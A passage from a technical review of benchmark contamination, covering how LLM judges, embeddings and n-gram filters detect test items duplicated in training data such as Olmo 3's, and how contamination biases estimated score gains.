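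The more serious limitation is that the judge never receives pairs that retrieval missed. The F1 scores above do not reflect this because the test supplied the pairs. Results for CodeForces, the set of competitive programming problems, suggest how much this can matter. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems when they checked only the nearest training text, and for 75.9% when they checked the 100 nearest texts in each of five training datasets. Yang and colleagues retrieved only the nearest text (k = 1) in some of their searches.

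The encoder also limits what the judge can find, because the judge checks only the texts it ranks highest. An encoder trained on English may give a Chinese translation a low similarity score. The translation can still reach the judge if few other texts score higher, but in a large corpus many probably will.

The direction of the search also matters. *MegaScience* (2025), which presents a dataset for training models in science, retrieved the five most similar test questions for each training question and removed the training question if Llama 3.3 70B judged any of the five to be a paraphrase. If a test question has twenty rewrites in the training data, a search from the test side with k = 5 would show the judge at most five of them. A search from the training side compares each rewrite with its own five nearest test questions, so all twenty could be caught, but it requires five calls to the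 judge for every training question.

Many developers also set a minimum similarity for candidates. NVIDIA sends a pair to its judge only if the similarity is at least 0.75 or half of the question's n-grams match. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots and other devices, sets the minimum at 0.8 and adds a human check after the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the share of duplicates at each similarity, using 128,408 pairs from the top 0.1% of matches. The share was below 1% for similarities under 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. Scores from different encoders are not comparable, but with this encoder a minimum of 0.8 would have discarded many duplicates before they reached the judge.

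An LLM judge is far more accurate than a similarity threshold on the pairs it reads. Xin tested a rule that relied mainly on a judge, with fixed limits for pairs the judge had not read. It reached 98.1% precision and 98.2% recall on the second set of math pairs, and 95.5% precision and 98.5% recall on the first. Precision on the first set was 81% when undecided pairs were counted as errors, so this rule would also have missed the 90% target. It removed six of the 80 reviewed problems, and none of these removals was a clear mistake. Across all sixteen collections, it removed 1,314 problems, compared with 16,067 for a similarity threshold of 0.80.

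In NVIDIA's test, the judge (Claude Opus 4.6) found 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, with one false alarm among the 12,763 unaltered questions. The next table shows recall for each type of alteration, counting an item as found if n-grams, embeddings or the judge detected it.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100% | 100% |
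| Question placed among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 97% | 93% |
| Translation | 95% | 79% |
| Only the middle of the text kept | 83% | 63% |
| More general version of the problem | 74% | 65% |
| Words deleted at random | 67% | 55% |

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* attributes the lower GPQA figures to the questions being short, which leaves less distinctive text to match. Some of the misses are hardly errors, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer reveal anything about the original, but the test still counts it as a duplicate.

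There was only one false alarm, but few were likely because questions from a different benchmark seldom share a template with the original. NVIDIA also told its judge to count a problem with the same method but new numbers as contamination, whereas Xin's reviewers labelled such pairs as distinct. A correct detection in NVIDIA's test could therefore be a false alarm in Xin's.

### Checking the judges and training cheaper ones

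To check their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against human decisions, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs of problems from CodeForces and MBPP by hand. When people considered two problems the same, the judge classified them as duplicates at least 96% of the time. In each category that people considered non-duplicates, it wrongly classified at most 5.5% of the pairs as duplicates.

The judge was weakest on what the researchers call "subset" pairs, in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem. It missed 30.4% of these (7 of 23) for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. The pair about binary strings and sums of integers from the first section is one of these. Recognising it requires working out how one problem turns into the other, which is hard to see from the wording.

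Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each pair and measured its consistency with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, so the judge usually repeated its answer, though it could have been repeating the same mistakes.

For MBPP, the judge was wrong in 4.5% of its judgments on unrelated pairs, so a test item with no duplicates would get four or five false flags from 100 unrelated candidates. This rate is uncertain because it comes from repeated judgments of only 20 pairs. For CodeForces, the judge flagged none of the 46 pairs that people had labelled unrelated or merely related.

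To remove false alarms, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck every pair the first judge flagged. It read only those pairs, so it could not recover duplicates the first judge had missed. The published error rates describe only the first judge. The researchers call their duplicate counts lower bounds because the first judge misses subset pairs, but that is true only if Gemini 3 Pro caught nearly all the false alarms.

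Running a large model on millions of pairs is expensive, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models to reproduce the judge's labels. They trained each model on about 13,000 labelled pairs, of which 9% were duplicates.

| Classifier | Test pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces (gpt-oss-20b) | 512 | 97.3% | 83.6% | 0.90 |
| MBPP (Qwen3-30B) | 560 | 97.7% | 89.3% | 0.93 |

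These figures measure agreement with the judge, because the judge also labelled the test pairs. If the judge recognises 70% of subset pairs and the CodeForces classifier finds 84% of those, the classifier's real recall on subset pairs would be only about 59%, assuming it finds none of the pairs the judge missed.

Precision would also be much lower on a random sample of corpus text because duplicates are rare there, as the calculation for the CodeForces classifier in the first section showed. A classifier like this can therefore replace the judge, but it still needs a retrieval step to supply candidates.

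Finally, Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard filters on the duplicates that their own search had confirmed. This tests recall on pairs that occurred naturally.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-gram, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Shared 50-character string, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | Not tested | 0.2% |
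| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These rates probably understate what the filters would remove from raw data. The pairs came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already removed many of the easy cases with an n-gram filter. The rates are also low because many of the pairs counted as duplicates share only an algorithm, which n-gram filters are not designed to find. But 19% of the MBPP pairs that the researchers sorted by type were paraphrases in the same language, which most researchers would count as contamination, and the filters together removed less than 1% of all the MBPP duplicates.

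## Searches of real training corpora

Researchers can use labelled pairs to measure how well a detector works, but they have to search the training data to learn how many duplicates a model has trained on. In 2023, Yang and colleagues searched public datasets with embeddings and an LLM judge, and counted the test items that had a rewritten version in each dataset.

| Training set | Texts searched | Benchmark | Items with a rewritten version |
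|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (sample of source code) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data (sample of source code) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca (synthetic coding exercises) | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama (sample of source code) | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
| MathInstruct (math exercises) | 262,000 | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
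| FLAN (questions with worked reasoning) | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

CodeAlpaca is 25 times smaller than the sample from the Stack, but it contains versions of two-thirds as many test items. An OpenAI model generated CodeAlpaca, so developers who train on synthetic data can pick up test items even if they don't copy any web pages. One match is an exercise to add up the numbers from 1 to n. Anyone who teaches beginners might set that exercise, so some of the matches may be coincidences rather than leaks.

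### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar method on far more text. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. The search had four steps:

1. Take a 1% sample of the two pretraining datasets, in proportion to their sources, and all of the three datasets used to turn the base model into an assistant. Those three hold about 2 million prompts with responses, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.
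2. Split the text into chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens and embed each chunk. This gave about 350 million texts to compare with each test item.
3. For each test item, select 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of the five datasets.
4. Have an LLM judge read each candidate next to the test item, and have a stronger model recheck the pairs it flags.

They searched for MBPP and CodeForces problems this way. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, they looked for exact copies of each puzzle among only the ten most similar texts. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, they inspected the closest matches by hand.

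| Benchmark | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | 468 | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% |
| MBPP | 257 | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | Exact copies of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR | 250 | None found |

The CodeForces figure was 78% in the first version of the study.

The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, which contained copies of at least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. A long puzzle copied verbatim shares many 13-grams with the test item, so these copies are not evidence against n-gram matching. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, but they had no model trained without the copies for comparison.

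For MuSR, the highest similarity was about 0.40, and the researchers conclude that Olmo 3's data contains no semantic duplicates of the benchmark. This conclusion is too strong for the pretraining data, because they searched only 1% of it. If an item has K duplicates scattered independently through the full data, the chance that a 1% sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99ᴷ.

| Duplicates in the full data | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
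|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If 50 of the 250 mysteries had one copy each, the sample would miss all 50 about 60% of the time. For the same reason, the search of the pretraining data mostly finds duplicates of items that people write about often.

For about 90% of MBPP items, the most similar text was a duplicate. Around 40% of the candidates from the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. At that rate, the 2 million prompts with responses would contain about 800 versions of each item.

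CodeForces duplicates are much rarer. The search confirmed 1,150 pairs from as many as 234,000 candidates (468 problems with 500 each), or about 0.5%. With so few real duplicates, even a small error rate matters. If the two judges together wrongly confirmed one candidate pair in 500, about 470 of the 1,150 pairs would be false alarms. The hand-labelled sample described in the previous section was too small to reveal an error rate that low.

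Similarity alone is a rough guide to which candidates are duplicates. The figures in the previous section imply that 15% to 40% of pairs were not duplicates even when their similarity was above 0.8. Many of the closest matches for ZebraLogic were well-known logic riddles from the web that differ from the test puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, which would suit a search that passes its matches to a judge but not a filter that deletes them automatically.

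### Forms of duplication

Even combined, the standard filters in the previous section's last table removed only 10.87% of the confirmed pairs for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

How bad this is depends on what the pairs look like. A language model sorted all 1,150 CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs, with at most five per task, into seven forms.

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
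|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

For CodeForces, the filters look much better if only near-verbatim copies and paraphrases count as contamination. Most researchers would call both forms contamination, and together they make up 290 pairs, about 25% of the total. The filters removed 125 pairs. If all of those were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases, the filters caught 43% of these two forms. They still missed at least 51 of the 176 near-verbatim copies.

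For MBPP, the definition makes little difference. Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases make up 21.5% of the sample, so filters that remove 0.57% of all pairs can have caught at most about 3% of these copies and paraphrases. One reason the filters miss so many is that MBPP questions are short. For example, "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." has ten words and 48 characters, so without its solution it is too short for a 13-gram or 50-character test.

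The percentages describe pairs, and the share of test problems with a copy or paraphrase could be quite different. The 290 CodeForces pairs would cover 62% of the 468 problems if each pair involved a different problem, but far fewer if most involved the same few popular ones. For anyone who counts only copies and paraphrases as contamination, the share of problems affected would be more useful than the 75.9%.

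Some matches are plainly rewrites of the test item. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and each cake Alice eats must be tastier than all her earlier ones. The matching training prompt changes the wording slightly but keeps the same players, rules and numerical limits. The response paired with it is wrong, so this match leaks the question without a correct answer. Bob is supposed to keep Alice's total low, but on his turns the code picks the option that gives her the most cakes.

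Other pairs match less closely than their labels indicate. The judge marked an MBPP task about sorting a dictionary by value as equivalent to a snippet with a Chinese comment asking for the same thing, but MBPP's reference solution sorts in descending order and the snippet sorts in ascending order. In another pair, a CodeForces problem is labeled a special case of a training problem, although the CodeForces problem allows inputs five times as long. A program that solves the training problem could be too slow for the CodeForces problem, which is the "hard version" of a problem whose easy version differs only in input size.

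### The dispute over same-algorithm matches

The largest group in both benchmarks consists of different problems that the same algorithm solves. Whether these are contamination depends partly on how strictly the judges applied the definition. Under the researchers' functional definition, learning the training problem must be enough to solve the test problem. The instructions for the final check were looser and required only that the training problem give significant algorithmic insight for a major part of the test problem. A text that helps with only most of a problem could pass, so some of the 75.9% may not meet the functional definition.

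A more basic objection is that much of this is ordinary learning. The sphere question matches a one-line C function in the pretraining data that returns (4/3) × π × x³. Whoever wrote it needed the volume of a sphere and had probably never heard of MBPP. Any large collection of code contains such functions, and a programmer who learns the formula from one has learned what the question tests. (The C function is actually wrong, because C divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers and gets 1. The same expression works in Python.)

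Removing every text of this kind would remove basic programming knowledge and make the model worse. On this view, finding a duplicate of every MBPP item is better evidence that MBPP is elementary than that it leaked.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that duplicates can arise independently, without a leak. They also discuss a broader form of the objection, which they call fundamental. Developers may no longer aim for models that handle unfamiliar tasks. They may instead try to include every common task in the training data, and a model built that way could be useful even if it generalises poorly. The researchers call this objection valid but make two replies:

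- Developers should then say openly that they have departed from the usual assumptions of machine learning. A test score predicts performance on new problems only if the test items are independent of the training examples.
- A model that only fills gaps between familiar examples may not be a practical substitute for one that can handle new kinds of problems, even if it fills those gaps perfectly.

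The first reply is hard to dispute, but it is about how developers describe a score, and it doesn't make the sphere function a case of contamination. The second depends on how models behave on unfamiliar problems, which counting duplicates can't show. The researchers' training experiments are more directly relevant to that question.

How much the dispute matters depends on what a score is used to show. Texts like the sphere function don't weaken an MBPP score quoted as evidence that a model can write simple, common functions, because the model will meet the same tasks in use. They do undermine a claim that the score shows reasoning about new problems, whether or not any test items leaked. Same-algorithm matches are a greater concern for CodeForces, where most of the difficulty is in finding the method.

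Angulo and colleagues ask whether secrecy would have prevented the exposure, and the answer differs between the two clearest cases. The rewritten problem about Alice, Bob and the cakes would not exist if the CodeForces original had been kept private, but anyone could still have written the sphere function without seeing MBPP.

### Searches for solutions

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched for the answers to test problems instead of the questions. For each problem, they moved a window the length of the reference solution through the code files, one character at a time, and scored each position by its edit distance from the solution. They then compared the 500 best matches with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs, which ignores variable names and layout. Each match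 received the higher of its two scores, and a score of 100 counted as a solution the model had seen.

| Code searched | MBPP solutions found | HumanEval solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (60 GB of Python) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| The Pile (95 GB from GitHub) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 20 of 164 (12.2%) |

The creators of the Stack had already removed string matches with both benchmarks, so these are solutions that remained afterwards.

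Edit distance and structural comparison each catch copies that the other misses. One match was almost identical to the MBPP solution, but most of it was commented out. It scored 91 by edit distance and 0 by structure. Another match had the same structure as the solution but different names, and it scored 79 by edit distance and 93 by structure.

The structural measure also produces false alarms. A function that counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more received a perfect score when compared with one that counts those that are zero or less. Short solutions are another problem. One MBPP task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the entire solution is to return n − 1, so a match is almost no evidence that the model saw the task.

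The threshold has a large effect here too. The share of HumanEval problems with a match in the Stack was 18.9% at a score of 100, 39.6% above 90 and 63.4% above 80. However, Riddell and colleagues searched only part of each corpus and looked for only one solution to each problem, so they would have missed correct solutions that work differently.

Yang and colleagues also found 31 HumanEval items in the Stack, but the matching count is probably a coincidence. They searched a much smaller sample and had a judge look for rewritten problems, so the two sets of 31 may not overlap much.

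### Searches for exact wording

N-gram and string searches can cover far more text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched 46 terabytes, including the Pile, DCLM (a filtered web corpus) and three months of web crawls from 2025. Its index stores the text in a compressed, rearranged form that lets a program count any string without reading through the corpus. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, and one machine built it in 50 days.

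One study cut each test item into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and measured the share that occurred anywhere in the corpus. It labeled an item "dirty" if that share was at least 80%, and "suspicious" if it was at least 20% but below 80%. Twelve of 24 benchmarks had what the study calls non-trivial contamination, which was highest in SQuAD, at about 40%.

The SQuAD figure counts matching passages, because Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question in reading tests. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and as with GPT-3's filter, such a match does not show that the questions or answers leaked. Matches in question-answering benchmarks are more serious, because most of the matching questions appeared with the correct answer. The crawls are also raw text, which developers filter before training.

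Other searches for shared wording have found very few matches. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a 13-gram search for 12 benchmarks in samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. Larger samples could only have raised these figures, since each added document could contain another match.

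*FLUX* (2026), a report on a training corpus, gives a rate that looks even smaller. An n-gram search for nine benchmarks flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, or four in a million, which the report calls negligible. But the number of documents is a poor measure of harm to a benchmark, because one web page that lists an entire benchmark would add just one document to the count and contaminate every item. The flagged documents contained 322 instances of MMLU items. If these were all different test questions, they would make up 2.3% of MMLU's 14,042.

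An item's age and fame also affect how often it appears. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) searched two corpora for complete WinoGrande validation items. They found none in the Pile and 22 of 1,267 (1.7%) in RedPajama, each of them once, in academic papers that quoted examples from the benchmark. Earlier work that they cite examined WinoGrande's predecessor, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which has only 273 items and had been public since 2012. It found 58.2% of that test in RedPajama and around 30% in the Pile.

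The choice of data to search also matters. *K2-Horizon* describes contamination as rare in all of its developers' data. Their 8-gram search gave more weight to rare n-grams and required closer matches for short items. But the published counts leave out the Arabic corpus and the reasoning examples used for fine-tuning, because removal was still under way. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3 were in data from a late training stage, which is a good reason to include fine-tuning data.

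These low rates are consistent with the high ones for Olmo 3. Most of the low rates come from multiple-choice tests and count only shared wording, while the Olmo 3 figures come mainly from programming problems and include shared algorithms. Spiesberger and colleagues provide the closest comparison of the two approaches on the same material. They ran filters on their confirmed pairs, and the two approaches gave very different results.

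### From one open corpus to closed ones

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat these searches on it. Whether a duplicate in Olmo 3's data is evidence about other developers' data depends on where it came from. The sphere function was in the pretraining data, much of which comes from the public web. Other developers also collect text from the web, so their corpora very probably contain similar functions. The ZebraLogic copies were in a dataset assembled for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, so they are no evidence that any other developer trained on the same puzzles.

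Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's because closed corpora are larger and developers increasingly use language models to rephrase existing text for training, which creates many paraphrases. They acknowledge that the rate may differ and that developers keep changing their filters. The Olmo 3 search shows that large numbers of semantic duplicates can survive a developer's n-gram filter, but it doesn't establish the rate for any other model.

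The researchers also warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated. They could find the duplicates only because its developers published the training data, and blaming those developers would encourage others to keep their data secret.

Researchers without access to the training data can still test whether a model reproduces benchmark items from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models on 20 benchmarks this way, with stricter levels that require the model to reproduce more than the question. A model that recites a long, distinctive test item has almost certainly seen it. However, models can train on an item without reciting it, and the paper warns that a result of zero does not establish that the training data is clean. The test is even less informative about semantic duplicates, because a model that learned from a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce the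 original wording.

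## Do models score higher on the items that matching flags?

A search of the training data shows which benchmark items have matches, but not whether those matches raised the model's score. The way to estimate this with the least compute is to score the finished model separately on the flagged and unflagged (or "clean") items, which requires no retraining. Developers then treat any advantage on the flagged items as the benefit of contamination.

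### The gap and the gain

The comparison produces two numbers. The gap is the flagged score minus the clean score. The gain is the score on the full benchmark minus the clean score, and it estimates how many points contamination added to the published result. If a rule flags a share f of the items, then

gain = S(all) − S(clean) = f × (S(flagged) − S(clean)),

because the full score is the weighted average of the other two. A large gap on a few items therefore produces a small gain.

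OpenAI published these figures for GPT-3 in 2020, using the any-match rule to label items "dirty". The table shows a selection of the more instructive cases. QuAC and RACE-m are reading tests, and Winograd is a set of pronoun puzzles.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Flagged score | Clean score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 152 of 10,042 (2%) | 86.2 | 79.2 | 0.1 |
| Word unscrambling | 705 of 10,000 (7%) | 76.2 | 37.4 | 2.8 |
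| RACE-m | 366 of 1,436 (25%) | 53.0 | 60.4 | −1.9 |
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 (29%) | 89.9 | 79.3 | 3.0 |
| Winograd | 164 of 273 (60%) | 90.2 | 86.2 | 2.4 |
| DROP | 8,898 of 9,536 (93%) | 37.0 | 29.5 | 7.0 |
| QuAC | 7,315 of 7,353 (99%) | 44.3 | 54.1 | −9.8 |

On most of the other benchmarks, the score hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that either its rule flagged far too much or contamination had little effect.

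The large differences are hard to interpret. QuAC had only 38 clean items, and the standard error of a score on 38 items can reach 8 points, so its negative gain means very little. DROP had enough clean items, but the matches were to its source passages, not its questions. OpenAI attributes the gap to the few remaining items being of a slightly different kind. In the word puzzles, many flagged items were trivial, such as palindromes in a task about reversing words, and removing them made the test harder.

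PIQA looks most like real contamination, because GPT-3's training data included some of the web pages that PIQA's question writers had used. GPT-3 scored lower on the clean items, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI therefore suspected that questions copied from web pages were easier. It could not prove this, so it marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

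### Judging the matching rule by the gain

Singh and colleagues used the gain to compare the n-gram rules described earlier, a procedure they call the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). Lowering the threshold (the share of an item that must match) flags more items. The gain rises if the model does unusually well on the added items and tends to fall if they are chance matches.

For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest value of

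z = gain / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of clean items. For GPT-3 on PIQA, σ is about 0.38 and N is 1,312, so the denominator is 1.05 percentage points and z is about 2.9. Dividing by the error discourages thresholds that leave only a handful of clean items, as happened with QuAC.

They tested four Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion, on 13 benchmarks. The longest-match rule with n = 8 worked best, and it was best to count matches that occurred even once in the training data. Setting a minimum of five or more occurrences left out items on which the models seemed to benefit.

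HellaSwag and PIQA were partial exceptions. Evaluators score them by which answer the model assigns the highest probability, so any phrase in the correct answer that also appears in the training data could raise that answer's probability. Rules that add up all the matches may detect this better than a rule that counts only the longest match. Singh and colleagues doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

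The estimated gains for the biggest Llama model were about 25 points on Big Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the largest Pythia models, they were roughly 2 to 8 points. There was no significant gain on Social-IQA or two other benchmarks under any rule. Meta had reported gains of only 0.9 to 3.1 points for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and MMLU. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers underestimated the effect, largely because strict matching rules left contaminated items in the clean group.

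But some of the new estimates may be too high. The best thresholds were about 0.05 for Big Bench Hard and 0.08 for MMLU. In a 100-token question, one eight-token match reaches 0.08. Big Bench Hard combines many kinds of task, each with its own standard wording, so a threshold that low could separate easy tasks from hard ones. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result also favours estimates that are high by chance.

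### Why model size does not settle the matter

If memorisation causes the gain, we might expect larger models to gain more, since they can memorise more. Singh and colleagues found this pattern in Llama models on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the larger Llama models gained less. The researchers suggest that those models already did so well on the clean items that they had little room to improve.

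Both patterns could also appear without any contamination. In a standard model from test theory, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. Suppose none of the flagged items leaked, but they are one unit easier than the clean ones.

| Score on clean items | Score on flagged items | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points |
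| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

The gap grows with ability on a hard benchmark and shrinks on an easy one, much as it did for the Llama models.

An example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. A GSM8K question asks how many wheels remain after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones did not. The closest training text mentions 73 motorcycles but 84 cars. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be chance. The larger models may have learned from a version of the problem, or they may just be better at arithmetic.

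### Flagged items may be easier

Leaks are seldom random, so flagged and clean items may differ in difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, presumably because more people write about common methods. Even a perfect detector would therefore flag items that are easier, on average, than the rest.

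*BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that contaminated questions had lower estimated difficulty and were worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. But difficulty was estimated from language models' answers, so the questions could look easy either because they are easy or because most of those models had already seen them.

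Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They used pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data included copies of certain test items, so the clean model's score is the correct one. They then assembled 500-item tests in which 30% of the items had leaked and tried several ways to recover the clean model's score. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

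| Method | Random items leaked, 1 copy | Random items leaked, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Medium items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Drop items flagged by ConTAM's threshold rule | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Replace likely leaked answers with predictions | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When easy items leaked, the published score was almost exactly right, because the model would have answered those items correctly anyway. Dropping the flagged items left a harder test, so the score on the remaining items was nearly 15 points too low, and a reader would mistake that gap for the benefit of contamination. When hard items leaked, dropping them left an easier test, so the score on the remaining items was too high. In these cases the rule flagged about 32% of the items, close to the share that had actually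 leaked, so flagging too many items can't explain the errors.

In most other settings the rule flagged about 60% of the items, twice the true share. Wei and colleagues applied the rule to a score based on the probability the model assigns to each text, so this result doesn't directly test n-gram matching. Their models were also trained only on exact copies.

The last row of the table uses a prediction of what the model would have answered without the leak. With pᵢ as the estimated probability that item i leaked, qᵢ as the predicted chance of a correct answer, and yᵢ as the actual result (1 or 0), the corrected score is

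(1/n) Σ [pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ].

A developer calibrates pᵢ by deliberately adding a few test items to the training data; about ten were enough for a useful correction. The prediction qᵢ comes from another language model and needs several hundred examples. The method worked well when the leaked items were random but made large errors when they were unusually easy or hard.

A stricter alternative is to compare only similar items. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of contamination tests that use a model's internal activations, sets a demanding standard for similarity. Without contamination, nobody should be able to guess an item's group from its text alone. Randomly assigning items to groups before training meets this standard exactly, but few benchmarks have a suitable comparison set. Matching can also leave few items to compare. In *Know2Guess* (2026), pairing high-risk and low-risk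 items by domain, question type and the benchmark's own categories left only ten items in each group.

### Missed duplicates shrink the gap

The second bias comes from leaked items that the matching rule fails to flag. They stay in the clean group and raise its score, so contamination seems to matter less than it does.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of a 1,000-item benchmark without any leaks, and solves 90% of items it has seen in some form. If 400 items leaked, the model solves 360 of those and 360 of the other 600, for a score of 72%. Contamination adds 12 points. Now suppose an n-gram rule flags the 100 verbatim copies and misses the 300 paraphrases.

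| Group | Items | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged verbatim copies | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| "Clean" group: missed paraphrases | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| "Clean" group: items that did not leak | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| Whole "clean" group | 900 | 630 | 70% |

The estimated gain is 72 − 70 = 2 points, a sixth of the true gain of 12 points. False alarms reduce the estimate further. If the rule also flagged 100 items that had not leaked, the clean score would be 71.25% and the estimated gain only 0.75 points.

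If a share c of the items leaked and the rule flags a share r of them and no clean items, the estimated gain is r(1 − c)/(1 − cr) times the true gain. This assumes that leakage raises scores equally on all leaked items and that flagged and unflagged items are equally difficult.

| Share of items leaked | Rule finds 25% | Rule finds 50% | Rule finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 47% | 89% |
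| 40% | 17% | 38% | 84% |
| 80% | 6% | 17% | 64% |

The estimate is worst when contamination is most widespread, because the group labeled clean then consists largely of leaked items. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP item they checked, so under their definition that benchmark has no clean group. A near-zero gap on MBPP could mean that duplicates don't raise scores, or that they raise them equally in both groups. Their training experiments also suggest that duplicates of some items can raise scores on other items in the same benchmark, so the clean score would include that benefit even if the detector were perfect.

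*IronLLM*, a recent example of the split, flagged items using n-gram matches in the pretraining data and embedding matches in the fine-tuning data. Removing the flagged items changed scores on eight benchmarks by amounts ranging from −1.7 points (GSM8K) to +2.3 points (MBPP), and the report describes most of the differences as small. But the embedding search did not cover the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Test items that were only paraphrased there would have stayed in the clean group, so the small differences do not show that contamination had little effect.

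The measured gain is too large when the flagged items are easier than the rest, and too small when matching misses duplicates. These errors can cancel out, so a gain of zero does not mean that both are absent.

### Comparing each item with itself

Some newer designs avoid the difference in difficulty by keeping the same items and changing something else about the test. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compare a model's score on the original items with its score on paraphrases of them. A model that memorised the wording should do better on the originals. Since a paraphrase can be harder than the original, they subtract the gap between the two scores for a Llama 2 model that they treat as clean. This correction is essential on HellaSwag, where even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

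The corrected difference averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and was −1.2 points for two models trained only on the legitimate training portion. Among 47 public models, the median was zero and the 95th percentile was 3.5 points, but one model reached 16.4 points on GSM8K.

The low figures for public models are weaker evidence than they appear. A model that learned from many rewordings of a question may do equally well on the original and the paraphrase, so the difference would be near zero. Models that had trained on the paraphrases scored −9.1, and Xiao and Cheng could detect them only by adding newly written questions. The baseline may also be partly contaminated, and any benefit it shares with a public model would cancel out. Meta found gains of 1 to 1.8 points on HellaSwag and MMLU when it analyzed Llama 2 7B.

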